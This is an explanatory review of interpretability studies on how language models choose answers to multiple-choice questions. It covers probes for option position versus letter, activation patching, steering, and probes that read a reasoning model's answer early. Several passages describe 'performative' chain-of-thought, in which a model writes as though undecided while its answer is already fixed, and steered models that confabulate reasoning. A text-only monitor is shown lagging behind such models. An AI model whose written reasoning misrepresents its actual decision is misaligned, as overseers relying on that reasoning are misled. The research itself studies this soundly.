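They left out the adjustment that the model normally makes for the distance between tokens. On HellaSwag, the best head in Llama 3.1 8B picked the right option 64.0% of the time, while the model's own output was right only 39.2% of the time. When they shuffled the options' contents but kept the labels in place, the head picked the right option both before and after the shuffle on 54.3% of questions. That figure would have been about 41% if the two results had been independent, so the score tends to follow the content. Removing all heads of this kind reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance.

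An option can get a high score in two ways. Its key may contain a mark of correctness that the query matches, which requires the question to come first. Or its key may contain a summary of the option's text, and the query a description of what the question asks for. The head then compares the two only at the end of the prompt, so the order doesn't matter. A binary probe has fixed weights and no query from the question, so it can detect the mark but can't make this comparison. When the options come first, it could only use cues in the options themselves, so its accuracy on those prompts would show how much of its usual accuracy comes from such cues.

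## Four-way answer probes tested on relabelled options

A mark at the end of an option concerns only that option, but to answer, a model also has to choose one of the four. Wong and colleagues therefore trained another probe, with the classes A to D, on activations from after the list, and then ran it on relabelled prompts. This is the most direct test so far of whether a four-way probe detects an option's position or its label.

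### Accuracy by layer and token

After the last option, each prompt continues with a line break, the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket. Wong and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at each of these tokens in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained the probes to predict the correct option on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions, with the options in their normal A-to-D format. That left about 237 questions for testing, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

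At the line break after the last option, probe accuracy becomes high in the middle layers, before the model has processed the word "Answer", and later declines. At the tokens of the answer prefix, accuracy stays low through more layers, then rises sharply in the late layers, often almost to its maximum. The pattern is the same in both models, and the probes also worked on the colour questions without further training.

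The usual chance level of 25% is too lenient a baseline at the line break. This token is also the end of the fourth option, where the binary probe can detect whether that option is correct. A four-way probe could use the same mark to recognise the questions whose answer is D and guess among A, B and C on the rest. Its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac13 = 50\%$$

The probe can reach 50% accuracy without information about which of the earlier options won, but it needs that information to do better. Wong and colleagues describe its accuracy as high, which suggests that it exceeds 50%, but separate accuracies for the four classes would be a useful check.

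### Scoring one output against two targets

The relabelling test leaves the texts in their slots and randomly reassigns the four letters. Here is one possible relabelling of an ARC question that Mueller and colleagues use as an example, "How does a tiger get stripes?":

| Slot | Standard prompt | Relabelled prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | A from its environment | B from its environment |
| second | B from its food | D from its food |
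| third | C from its offspring | A from its offspring |
| fourth | D from its parents | C from its parents |

The correct letter was D and is now C. The experimenter runs the model on the relabelled prompt, gives the activation to the probe without retraining it, and gets one output. This is how each possible output counts:

| Probe's output | Slot score (target D) | Label score (target C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
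| D | right | wrong |
| C | wrong | right |
| A or B | wrong | wrong |

D is the slot target because the fourth option was always D in training.

At the line break after the last option, the label score collapses in every layer, while the slot score stays high in the middle layers. Near the point where the model answers, the slot score collapses and the label score rises almost to its maximum in the late layers.

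Relabelling can also change which option a model picks, as it did for 14% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Teng and colleagues' tests. Such changes are unlikely to explain the results here, because the late probes recover the new correct letter on nearly every question, so the models were probably still answering most of the relabelled questions correctly.

### Why one score falls when the other is high

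The two scores come from the same output, so they are not independent. When the targets differ, the output can match at most one of them. Random relabelling leaves the correct option's letter unchanged on a quarter of prompts, where one output can be right on both scores, so

$$\text{slot score} + \text{label score} \le \tfrac34 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 125\%$$

If the slot score is 90%, the label score can't exceed 35%, however much label information the activation contains. The collapse of the label score in the middle layers therefore shows that the probe relied on the slot, having been trained on prompts where either the slot or the label would have worked. It isn't evidence that the label is missing from those layers. The whole-vector patches between prompts with swapped labels showed that the line breaks after options do hold label information.

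The same limit applies near the point of answering. Once the label score is close to 100%, the slot score has to drop to about 25% or lower, so this drop doesn't show that information about the slot has disappeared from the residual stream. To test whether it has, an experimenter would have to train a new slot probe on relabelled prompts.

The high label score at the opening bracket is also unsurprising. The model computes its next-token scores from the last-layer vector at that position, so a linear probe on that vector can succeed by learning something close to the output matrix's rows for A, B, C and D. The high slot score before the answer prefix and the rise of the label score in late layers are more informative.

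### A winner in "content space" or a place in the list

Wong and colleagues conclude that models first "select a winner in content space" and then bind it to a symbol. The results fit this order, and so do the Olmo patches, in which the choice took effect at layer 24 and the symbol only at layer 29. It is harder to justify the claim that the first stage selects content, because relabelling doesn't move the texts. The text "from its parents" is still the fourth option, so a probe that follows the text can't be distinguished from one that follows the slot.

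The probe's accuracy suggests that it relies on the winning option's slot rather than its text, because the text alone would leave a four-way probe at chance on new questions. Relabelling rules out the letter as the main basis for the probe's output in the middle layers, which leaves the winning option's position in the list. Wong and colleagues compare the signal to Mueller and colleagues' ordering IDs, which is a better description than "content space".

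Moving the options together with their labels would test this. If "D from its parents" became the second option, a probe that detects the slot should output B, while one that depends on the text or the letter should still output D. Combined with the relabelling results for the same questions, this test would also reveal a signal that mixes slot and label.

Neither rearrangement shows whether the model tracks an option's position from the start or the end of the list. In a list of four, the fourth option is always last, so the signal could represent either "fourth" or "last". Lists of different lengths would distinguish the two. In a list of six, the fourth option is third from the end, as B is in a list of four. For this option, a probe should output D if it detects position from the start and B if it detects position from the end. Mueller and colleagues have already made versions of the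 colour task with two to ten options.

### Patching the probe's directions

To test whether the signal affects the answer, Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the activation that the probe can use:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{cf}} + P\,(r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{cf}})$$

Here $r_{\text{orig}}$ comes from the original prompt and $r_{\text{cf}}$ from the counterfactual one. $P$ projects onto the span of the four rows of the probe's weight matrix, so the patch replaces at most four directions out of several thousand.

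As in the experiments with the binary probe, the counterfactual prompt swaps either the labels or the texts of the correct option and another option. Only swapping the texts can reveal an effect of the slot. In the white-object prompt, swapping the labels A and C leaves white in the first slot, so copying "first" from the original prompt changes nothing, even if the model relies on the slot. Swapping the texts moves white to the third slot, so copying "first" should make the model answer A again.

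| What the copied directions hold | Labels swapped | Texts swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the winner's slot | no effect | restores A |
| the winner's label | restores A | restores A |

Patching had almost no effect with either swap at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The effect increased at the colon and became strong at the opening bracket. A slot signal would have no effect with swapped labels anyway, so the important result at the first two positions is the one with swapped texts, where the copied slot was different and the answer still didn't follow it. At the bracket, the strong effect with swapped labels means that the copied directions hold more than slot information.

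Some faithfulness values at the bracket are above 1. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the counterfactual and original logits that the patch closes. Suppose the logit of A is 20 in the original run and 14 in the counterfactual run, and the patch raises it to 21.5. Then

$$F = \frac{21.5 - 14}{20 - 14} = 1.25$$

The patch overshoots, raising the logit of A above its value in the original run. This can happen because the patched vector is a hybrid, and the parts kept from the counterfactual run may lower the logit of A less than the corresponding parts of the original vector do. Wong and colleagues take the overshoot as a sign that the probe's directions are closely tied to the output. It doesn't mean that the model is more confident than in the original run, because the measure ignores the logits of the other letters.

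### Is the early signal a decision?

Wong and colleagues write in their introduction that models commit to a winning option before the prompt asks for an answer. Their patching results support the weaker claim that, by the end of the list, an activation contains enough information to identify the winner. Overwriting the directions that identify it leaves the answer almost unchanged, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their results that these signals do not determine the answer by themselves.

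The model may not need this token, because later tokens can attend directly to the options in the prompt. Sun and colleagues' decision heads attend to the end of the chosen option and copy information from there to the last token. Changing the binary probe's direction at the ends of two options also had a clear effect on the answer, whereas patching the four-way probe's larger subspace after the list did not. Mueller and colleagues' pointer could also pass directly from the options to the last token. In the middle layers of Gemma-2 2B, they isolated the answer's slot first at the label of the correct option and then at the last token of the prompt, but they didn't patch the line break after the options.

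This makes one of Wong and colleagues' explanations less likely. They suggest that accuracy at the line break declines in later layers because attention heads have by then copied the winner to the answer prefix, so it no longer has to be stored at the line break. If the heads copied it from there, patching the line break before the copying should have changed the answer. A simpler possibility is that the late layers at a line break mostly predict the next token, which is always "Answer".

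The patch could also have missed a signal that the model uses, because the directions that best predict the winner may not be the ones that later layers read. Patching the whole vector would reduce this risk. Another test would block attention from the answer prefix to the options but not to the line break after them. If the model still answered correctly, the line break alone would hold enough information to produce the answer.

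### Order of mention in other lists

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar place signal in a task without lettered options. Each prompt lists short facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", then asks about one of the people. Zhou measured how the activation at the last token changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. The resulting vector also works on lists with new names and foods. In tests with four facts, adding such a vector made the model answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01% of cases.

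One experiment separates the order of names from the order of facts, which usually coincide. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, the activations for such questions were closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for a third one in at least 96% of cases, so the signal reflects the order of facts rather than names. Zhou also added filler text to separate the order of the facts from their distance in tokens. The signal matched order far more often than distance in Qwen, and did so by smaller margins in Gemma and Llama.

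The signal changes with depth much as it does in multiple choice, where the four-way probes find a slot in the middle layers and a letter later. In Gemma, Zhou copied the whole last-token vector from one list into another. In early layers, this had no effect on the answer. At layer 22 (counting from 0), in 72% of cases, the model answered with the item in the receiving list that was at the same place as the original list's answer. At layer 23, in 67% of cases, the first word of the answer came from the original list. The vector had switched from carrying the answer's place to carrying the answer itself. The early multiple-choice signal is therefore plausibly a list index, although Zhou's activations come from the last token, not from the end of a list of options.

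### Separate probes for place and object

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, September 2026) separately measures how much an activation holds about an item's place and about its content. Zhou's experiments and the frozen four-way probe don't measure how much of the content is present alongside the place. The study compares ways of giving a transformer information about token positions. Each prompt lists 20 objects in lettered boxes, with clauses such as "the hat is in Box C". Enouen and Galhotra trained two linear probes on the activations at the box letters. One predicts the item's place in the list, from 1 to 20 (chance level 5%), and the other predicts which of 82 objects is in the box (chance level about 1.2%). The objects appear in random places, so knowing the place doesn't help to predict the object.

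They trained the probes on 20,000 activations from 1,000 prompts and tested them on another 1,000 prompts. The models are small, with 665 million parameters and 30 layers, and the probes use layer 15, the last one before the models retrieve an answer. The models come in three designs, all of which use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. In the first design, every layer uses RoPE and can attend to the whole prompt. In the other two, half of the layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and one of these designs also removes RoPE from the other half. Each design has two versions, one trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and the other on texts of up to 32,000.

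| Design | Place, 16K | Object, 16K | Place, 32K | Object, 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE, no windows | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| windows in half the layers, RoPE everywhere | 91.6% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| windows in half the layers, RoPE only there | 82.7% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 99.5% |

Restricting RoPE to the windowed layers lowers the place probe's accuracy by 11 to 12 points and leaves the object probe's accuracy practically unchanged. A single probe tested on rearranged prompts couldn't have shown this, because it would have tracked either the place or the object, even though the same activation holds both in all six models.

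A probe can predict place accurately even if the model doesn't mainly use place to answer. Enouen and Galhotra also patched the last token between pairs of prompts in which searching by place and searching by object would lead to different boxes. In the 16K model with RoPE everywhere, the place probe was 94.8% accurate, but only 17.6% of the patched answers followed the place, while 56.6% followed the object. The comparison is indirect because the probes and patches used different tokens, but it is another case in which a probe could read an index that had limited influence on the answer.

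Reliance on place also varies among larger models. Enouen and Galhotra ran similar patches on 22 of them, using 29 kinds of question about lists of 20 entries. They counted how often the answer followed the place, the item named in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer. The answer followed place most often in all 13 models that use RoPE the same way in every layer, including Qwen3-8B. In all nine models that vary RoPE between layers, including the Gemma 4 family, it followed one of the other two more often than place. The slot signal in Wong and colleagues' models could therefore be weaker in models with newer designs. But the difference may not matter with only four options, because according to *Mixing Mechanisms*, place accounts well for models' answers in lists of two or three entries.

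### A multiple-choice version

Enouen and Galhotra's probes identify an item at the token where it appears, whether or not the question asks about it, but an answer probe has to identify the chosen item at a token after the whole list. A multiple-choice version would therefore need three probes, for the slot, label and text of the chosen option, at both the line break after the options and each token of the answer prefix. The order of the texts and the letters would both have to vary at random in the training prompts.

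For the text probe, the same option texts have to recur in many questions without the prompt stating the answer. The questions could draw their options from a fixed pool of, say, 80 familiar objects, ten in each of eight categories, and ask which one is a tool. The word "tool" would still narrow the answer to ten objects, so the text probe's baseline should be about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 80. The experiment would also need many more prompts than Enouen and Galhotra's. Each of their prompts supplies 20 training examples, whereas a multiple-choice prompt supplies only one per read position because it has only one chosen option.

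If the model represents the winning option at the line break only by its position in the list, the slot probe should succeed there and the text probe should do no better than its baseline. If the text probe also succeeds, the term "content space" would be at least partly right. The label probe would show whether the letter is already available before the answer prefix, which the frozen four-way probe could not show.

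Patching could then test which of these the model uses. The paired prompts in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which Enouen and Galhotra reuse, give each possible route to the answer a different output, and the same idea fits a four-option list exactly. Suppose the target prompt is the usual white-object question, with the options A white, B grey, C black and D brown. The source prompt states that the object is brown and lists B grey, C brown, A white and D black, so its answer is C, in the second slot. Copying activations from the source to the target can have four results:

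| What the copied activations supply | Target model's answer |
| --- | --- |
| the slot (second) | B |
| the label (C) | C |
| the text (brown) | D |
| nothing the model uses | A |

Patching the probe's directions at the line break alone had almost no effect, so the experimenter should also patch one layer at a time, copying the whole vectors at all the tokens after the list. If the answer is still A after a patch in the middle layers, the model must be getting its choice from the options themselves in a later layer.

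## Probes that predict the answer letter before and during written reasoning

In the relabelling experiments, the model had to answer with a letter straight away. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and its choice may be fixed long before it gives the letter. Boppana and colleagues looked for signs of this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. For easier questions, they kept 5,280 from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The harder ones were the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level biology, chemistry or physics. For every question, they gave the model four options, (A) to (D), and instructed it to reason and then give only the letter of its answer.

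The probe is trained to predict that final letter, whether or not it is the correct answer. Its input is the activations from the start of the prompt up to some point in the reasoning. If its prediction matches the final letter a tenth of the way through the reasoning, the activations up to that point are enough to identify the option the model will pick.

### How an attention probe pools over tokens

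A linear probe takes the activation at one token, and in a long piece of reasoning it's hard to know in advance which token to take. An *attention probe* learns where to look. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the formula for a single score, and the version with four classes needs one such score per letter:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top a_t)}{\sum_{s \le T}\exp(q^\top a_s)}, \qquad z_k = \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t \, v_k^\top a_t$$

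Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $T$ is the last token so far. The query vector $q$ determines each token's weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The value vector $v_k$ maps each activation to a number for letter $k$. The weighted sum of these numbers is the letter's score $z_k$, and a softmax over the four scores gives the probabilities.

In an example with three tokens, only the last has information about the answer. Its value for B is 4, and the other two have values of 0. A plain average would give B a score of 1.3. If the last token's query score is 3 and the others' are 0, the last token gets 91% of the weight and B's score is 3.6. The probe learns the query and the values together, so it can find informative tokens without anyone marking them.

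Boppana and colleagues cut the training responses at random points so the probes would work on text of any length. They trained one probe per layer and report the best layer.

Pooling makes it harder to tell where the answer is stored. The probe's input includes the prompt, and the line break after each option may hold most of what the probe needs. Wong and colleagues found information there about whether the option is correct, as well as information that depends on the option's label. An attention probe could use its query to find the correct option and its values to detect that option's slot or label. It would then output the right letter even if no token in the reasoning represented the choice.

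Such marks do affect answers that come after written reasoning. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* finds a correctness direction in three model families, at the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Adding this direction to the activations (steering) makes a model write reasoning that supports the chosen option.

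The activations at earlier tokens don't change as the model writes more, so a probe that puts nearly all its weight on the option list will give the same output throughout, whatever the model computes later. Boppana and colleagues describe a history question on which the probe gives B over 90% from the end of the prompt, while the model goes through all four options three times. The probe's output might be steady because the model favored B throughout, or only because the probe kept using the same few tokens. The second explanation can't account for every case, because on a question about Python the probe's prediction changes just as the written reasoning corrects a mistake about versions 2 and 3. Plotting the weights $\alpha_t$ would help distinguish these explanations.

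### Accuracy of the attention probe

These are the accuracies for DeepSeek-R1 on 528 held-out MMLU-Redux questions:

| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer |
| --- | --- |
| attention probe | 87.98% |
| linear probe on single tokens | 31.85% |
| attention probe trained on random targets | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues computed each figure by averaging over all token positions in a question, then over questions. The 87.98% therefore includes the end of the reasoning, where the model has often written its answer down and accuracy is close to perfect, so it doesn't measure accuracy at the start. Their analysis of confidence better shows how early the answer is available. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step of reasoning to the last.

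The linear probe's poor result is compatible with the good results Wong and colleagues got from linear probes. They trained a separate probe for each token of a fixed prompt, whereas this probe used the same weights at every point in a long and varied text. It also used the training settings that worked best for the attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from about 25% to 88% across the settings tried, so the linear probe might have done somewhat better with settings tuned for it.

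The probe trained on MMLU-Redux also works on GPQA-Diamond, where it scores 67.77% for R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions changed these figures by at most 0.2 points. GPQA's option texts have little in common with MMLU's, but the slots and labels are the same, so this transfer is what one would expect from a probe that detects a slot or a label.

The answer becomes readable later in smaller models. For versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion.

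Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early prediction on the 7-billion-parameter version. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final letter with 29.4% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 26.7%. Accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. But the probe pooled over only the last 64 tokens, which would usually exclude the option list a quarter of the way through. When they pooled over the whole text in another model, Qwen3-8B, the probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the reasoning had mentioned any letter. This isn't a clean comparison because the models differ, but the results are consistent with the early signal coming largely from the prompt.

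### Forced answering and early exit

*Forced answering* also provides evidence for early answers, without using a probe. The experimenter cuts the reasoning short, inserts the start of the final answer and records the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* had earlier truncated reasoning in this way to test whether models depend on it. If a model gives the same letter after 5% of its reasoning as after all of it, it could have answered at 5%, whether or not a probe can decode the letter at that point.

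Boppana and colleagues compared the probe and forced answering with a *monitor*, a second model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text so far and tried to infer which answer the first model would give. It could also return "N/A". On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model keeps writing as though undecided although its answer is already available.

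They measure this by comparing how fast the accuracies of the probe and the monitor rise. If the probe stayed at 90% throughout while the monitor rose steadily from 50% to 90%, the difference in slope would be 0.4. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks is smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Part of the early gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which are not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to return "N/A" when in doubt. A monitor following these instructions will lag behind a probe that always has to pick a letter. But the instructions were the same for both datasets, so they can't explain the difference between the datasets in R1.

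The best evidence comes from early exit, in which the experimenter stops the reasoning once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and takes the probe's letter as the answer. With R1 and a threshold of 95%, early exit cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 67.7% and kept 96.7% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut token use by 33.4% with no loss of accuracy. With GPT-OSS, it cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 61.3% and kept 94.9% of the model's accuracy.

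These accuracies measure how often the probe's predictions match the correct answers, not the model's answers. A preference for one letter regardless of the text would be right on only about a quarter of questions if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. So the early signal must depend on the content of the options, even if the probe detects it only as a position or a label. The model has done much of the computation needed to choose an answer by the time the probe becomes confident.

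### What random targets rule out

The attention probe is more flexible than a linear one, so it might compute the answer itself instead of detecting the model's. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random targets. It scored 28.24%, about the same as always choosing the most common letter, and they conclude that the real probe isn't doing extra computation of its own.

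The control with random letters can't rule out that a probe works out the correct option from the texts alone. Even a probe powerful enough to do this would have no rule to learn from random letters, so it would score at chance on new questions. The control does rule out a high score that comes from the scoring procedure or from the architecture regardless of the targets. Activations from a network with random weights would be a better test for computation by the probe, since they preserve a good deal about the text but nothing the model has learned.

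The control also can't distinguish a probe for slot from a probe for label, since either would pass. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test with rearranged options, and shuffling the order across the dataset would still have left each slot with the same label.

### What survives if the probe detects a slot or a label

Most of the conclusions about timing would still hold if the probes read an option's position or letter rather than its content. Anyone who has the prompt can look up the text of the third option or option C, so an early signal of position or letter identifies the eventual answer as well as an early content signal would. Early exit would also work, as long as the new prompts have the same format. The finding that answers are available earlier on easy questions than on hard ones would hold too.

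But Boppana and colleagues also describe the probe's output as the model's internal belief. A belief about history should concern what "New World Order" meant, but the probe's output on that question was only the letter B. To support the stronger description, the probe should output the new letter for the same answer text early in the reasoning when the options are reordered. Accuracy over many questions doesn't establish this for each one.

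The exceptions would be questions on which the model's answer depends on the order of the options. Phi-3-mini answered A to the radiator question in all four rotations. If a reasoning model did the same on some question, a probe could predict A from the start with high confidence, and the prediction would count as correct because the target is the model's own answer. The probe would have detected a leaning towards A or the first slot, rather than a stable opinion about which option is right.

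Ok and colleagues' formula implies that such cases could occur even if the target letters were evenly spread. R1's MMLU-Redux results probably contain few of them, because early exit keeps nearly all of the model's accuracy and more accurate models tend to flip less. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model is less sure, such cases could matter more.

If the activations identify the chosen option only by its slot, the model may have chosen an option without yet having its letter ready, as in Olmo between layers 24 and 28. A label code would not leave this uncertainty. Forced answering can't settle whether the letter is ready, because the model has a full pass through its layers in which to convert the slot into a letter. Forced answering does support the claim that the model could answer early, but the model may not compute the letter until it has to output it.

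### Yes-or-no answers in a random order

A probe can be trained to predict the answer itself, rather than its letter, when the same few answers recur in every question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used four yes-or-no tasks in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. Models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. One prompt asks about "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up", with "No, the sentence is implausible" as option A and "Yes, the sentence is plausible" as option B. Other prompts, chosen at random, reverse the order.

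The models were two versions of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None of them is a reasoning model, but the prompts ask for reasoning and end with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. For each task, they sorted 500 training questions by the model's eventual answer, with the letter converted back to yes or no. They then subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting vector $w$ is the probe, and a new activation gets a high score if it points in a similar direction.

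So the target is the meaning of the answer and not its letter. To see what the random order contributes, suppose that the activation for question $i$ is

$$x_i = y_i\,u + z_i\,v + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and $z_i$ is $+1$ if the chosen option is A and $-1$ if it is B. The vector $u$ carries the content, $v$ carries slot and label together, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. If "yes" were always option A, then $z_i = y_i$, and the difference between the averages would be $2(u+v)$. With a random order, $z_i$ has about the same average in both groups, so $v$ cancels and only $2u$ is left. With 250 questions in each group, the leftover part of $v$ would typically have a coefficient of about 0.09.

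The random order also protects the test. A probe that detected only "first" or "A" would have an AUROC of about 0.5, because the first option is "yes" half the time. Cox and colleagues' results are far above that on three of the four tasks. The table gives the range over the five models, along with the share of answers that changed when they tampered with the reasoning:

| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning made to imply the opposite |
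| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probe predicts the model's answer, which isn't always correct. Gemma 2 2B answers only 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a score that perfectly separated real anachronisms from the rest would have an AUROC of roughly 0.77 against the model's answers, compared with 0.997 for the probe.

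It is less clear that the probe detects a choice between options. The sentence comes before the options, and the model could represent "this is anachronistic" without having connected it to A or B. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes find general concepts of this kind, because when they applied the output matrix to the probe vectors, some of the top tokens were words such as "impossible" and "unacceptable". A second probe, trained to predict the letter from the same activations, would show whether the model had also linked its answer to an option by then. If that probe stayed near 0.5, the model would have an answer but would not yet have linked it to a position or letter.

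This experiment has nearly the opposite limitation to the R1 experiment. Boppana and colleagues can identify the option that the model will pick, but they can't tell whether the signal would follow the option's text if that text moved to another letter. Cox and colleagues found a signal that follows the meaning of the answer, but haven't shown that it is tied to a particular option.

The last column gives reason not to treat either kind of signal as a final decision. The probe is almost perfect on anachronisms, yet reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers in every model. Each percentage comes from only 50 questions, all of which the model had first answered correctly, but the effect is too large to be noise. An early reading can predict the answer well because the model's own reasoning normally agrees with it. The probes are weakest on logical deduction,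 but removing the reasoning there changed at most 20% of the answers. The models may work out those answers at the end, or hold them earlier in a form that the difference of averages misses.

### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. At every token after the prompt they changed the activation in the probe's best layer to

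$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to push towards "yes" and a negative one to push towards "no". They used questions that the model had answered correctly and counted how often the answer flipped. As a baseline, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$.

The paper reports, as its main result, that steering flipped over 50% of answers. It plots flip rates against steering strength for each task and model but does not tabulate them. In every combination of task and model, the probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models.

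Flip rates well above one half are evidence that a direction carries content. A model that steering had reduced to guessing would change its answer about half the time, and the random vectors do level off at around that rate. A direction that simply favoured the letter B would also flip about half the answers, those that had been at A. To push nearly every answer from "yes" to "no", a direction has to raise B in some prompts and A in others, which a fixed slot or label preference can't do. Rates near one half aren't evidence of content unless the experimenter also reports them separately for the two orders.

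Strong steering also damages the output. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning behind flipped answers. In *confabulation*, the model generates a false premise that supports its new answer. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B equated telling on people with whistleblowing and described it as commendable. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B generated the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rated the statement that they were cheapest as implausible. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. Another 108 had both false premises and an answer that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion.

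Cox and colleagues argue from the non-entailment cases that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. The vector is added at every token the model writes, including those just before the answer letter, so it can push the model towards "no" at the last moment. Changing the activation only at the colon would test whether the early signal has a lasting effect.

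The method had little success on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. Even on that task, steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models make more of the decision while they write. Boppana and colleagues' early readings from the larger GPT-OSS 120B seem to suggest the opposite, but they used different tasks and a probe that pools over the whole prompt, while Cox and colleagues' probe uses a single token. Training an attention probe on the yes-or-no tasks to predict the answer's meaning, with the options in random order, would remove the differences in probe and task.

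## Telling the final answer apart from the option about to be mentioned

A model that reasons in writing about a multiple-choice question usually names several options before it settles on one. When it writes "Option C fails because", the activation just before the letter must encode C in some form for the model to output it. An answer probe that outputs C at that point may therefore have detected the next word rather than the final answer. Training can encourage this, because the next option named near the end of the reasoning is often the one the model picks. A probe trained there to predict the final letter would do equally well by detecting either.

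Han and colleagues published a test for this in November 2026, partly in response to Boppana and colleagues' finding that a model's final answer letter is readable early in its reasoning.

### Two targets at the same token

The method, which they call emission-controlled dual-target probing, gives each token $t$ two targets. $F$ is the model's final answer, and $M_t$ is the option it will mention next. Han and colleagues train the same type of probe once for each target, on activations from the same tokens, and compare the two at tokens where the targets differ. Each target has its own baseline, because the answers may be less evenly spread for one than for the other. With $a$ for accuracy and $b$ for the baseline, the gap is

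$$G = (a_M - b_M) - (a_F - b_F)$$

Their main results come from DecisionDepth, a synthetic reasoning task whose candidate answers are interchangeable by design. They kept runs in which the model answered correctly but mentioned a wrong candidate first, and they took the activation just before that mention. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Target | Accuracy | Baseline | Accuracy above baseline |
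| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| next mention | 96.6% | 23.4% | 73.2 points |
| final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% | 3.5 points |

The reported gap was 0.696, which matches 0.732 − 0.035 to within rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.575. In Qwen, the option about to be mentioned became readable at layer 20, while the final answer stayed below the preset threshold at every layer.

The high score for predicting the next option mentioned is unsurprising, since the model was about to write it. The second probe's poor result is more informative. At these tokens, a probe could identify a candidate answer almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the model's final answer.

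### Planting a signal of known size

A faulty probe would also produce a low score, so the 22.1% needs a separate check. Hewitt and Liang's random targets guard against a high score that a probe gets by memorising. A *planted signal* guards against a falsely low score. The experimenter inserts a signal of known size and checks that the instrument detects it, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains.

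Han and colleagues planted the final answer by adding the right candidate's embedding $e_F$, the vector that represents it, to every activation:

$$h' = h + d\,e_F$$

They then retrained the probe at three doses $d$:

| Dose | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |

The probe can clearly detect an answer when one is present, but it is harder to say how weak the natural signal must be. The planted signal is added to whatever the activations already hold, so a planted score should exceed the natural one in any case, and what matters is the size of the difference. In Qwen, the natural signal raises the score 3.5 points above the baseline and the smallest dose adds another 2.8, so the two could be about equally strong. But in Llama, the smallest dose lowered the score by 2.3 points, which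 suggests that retraining alone can shift scores by that much.

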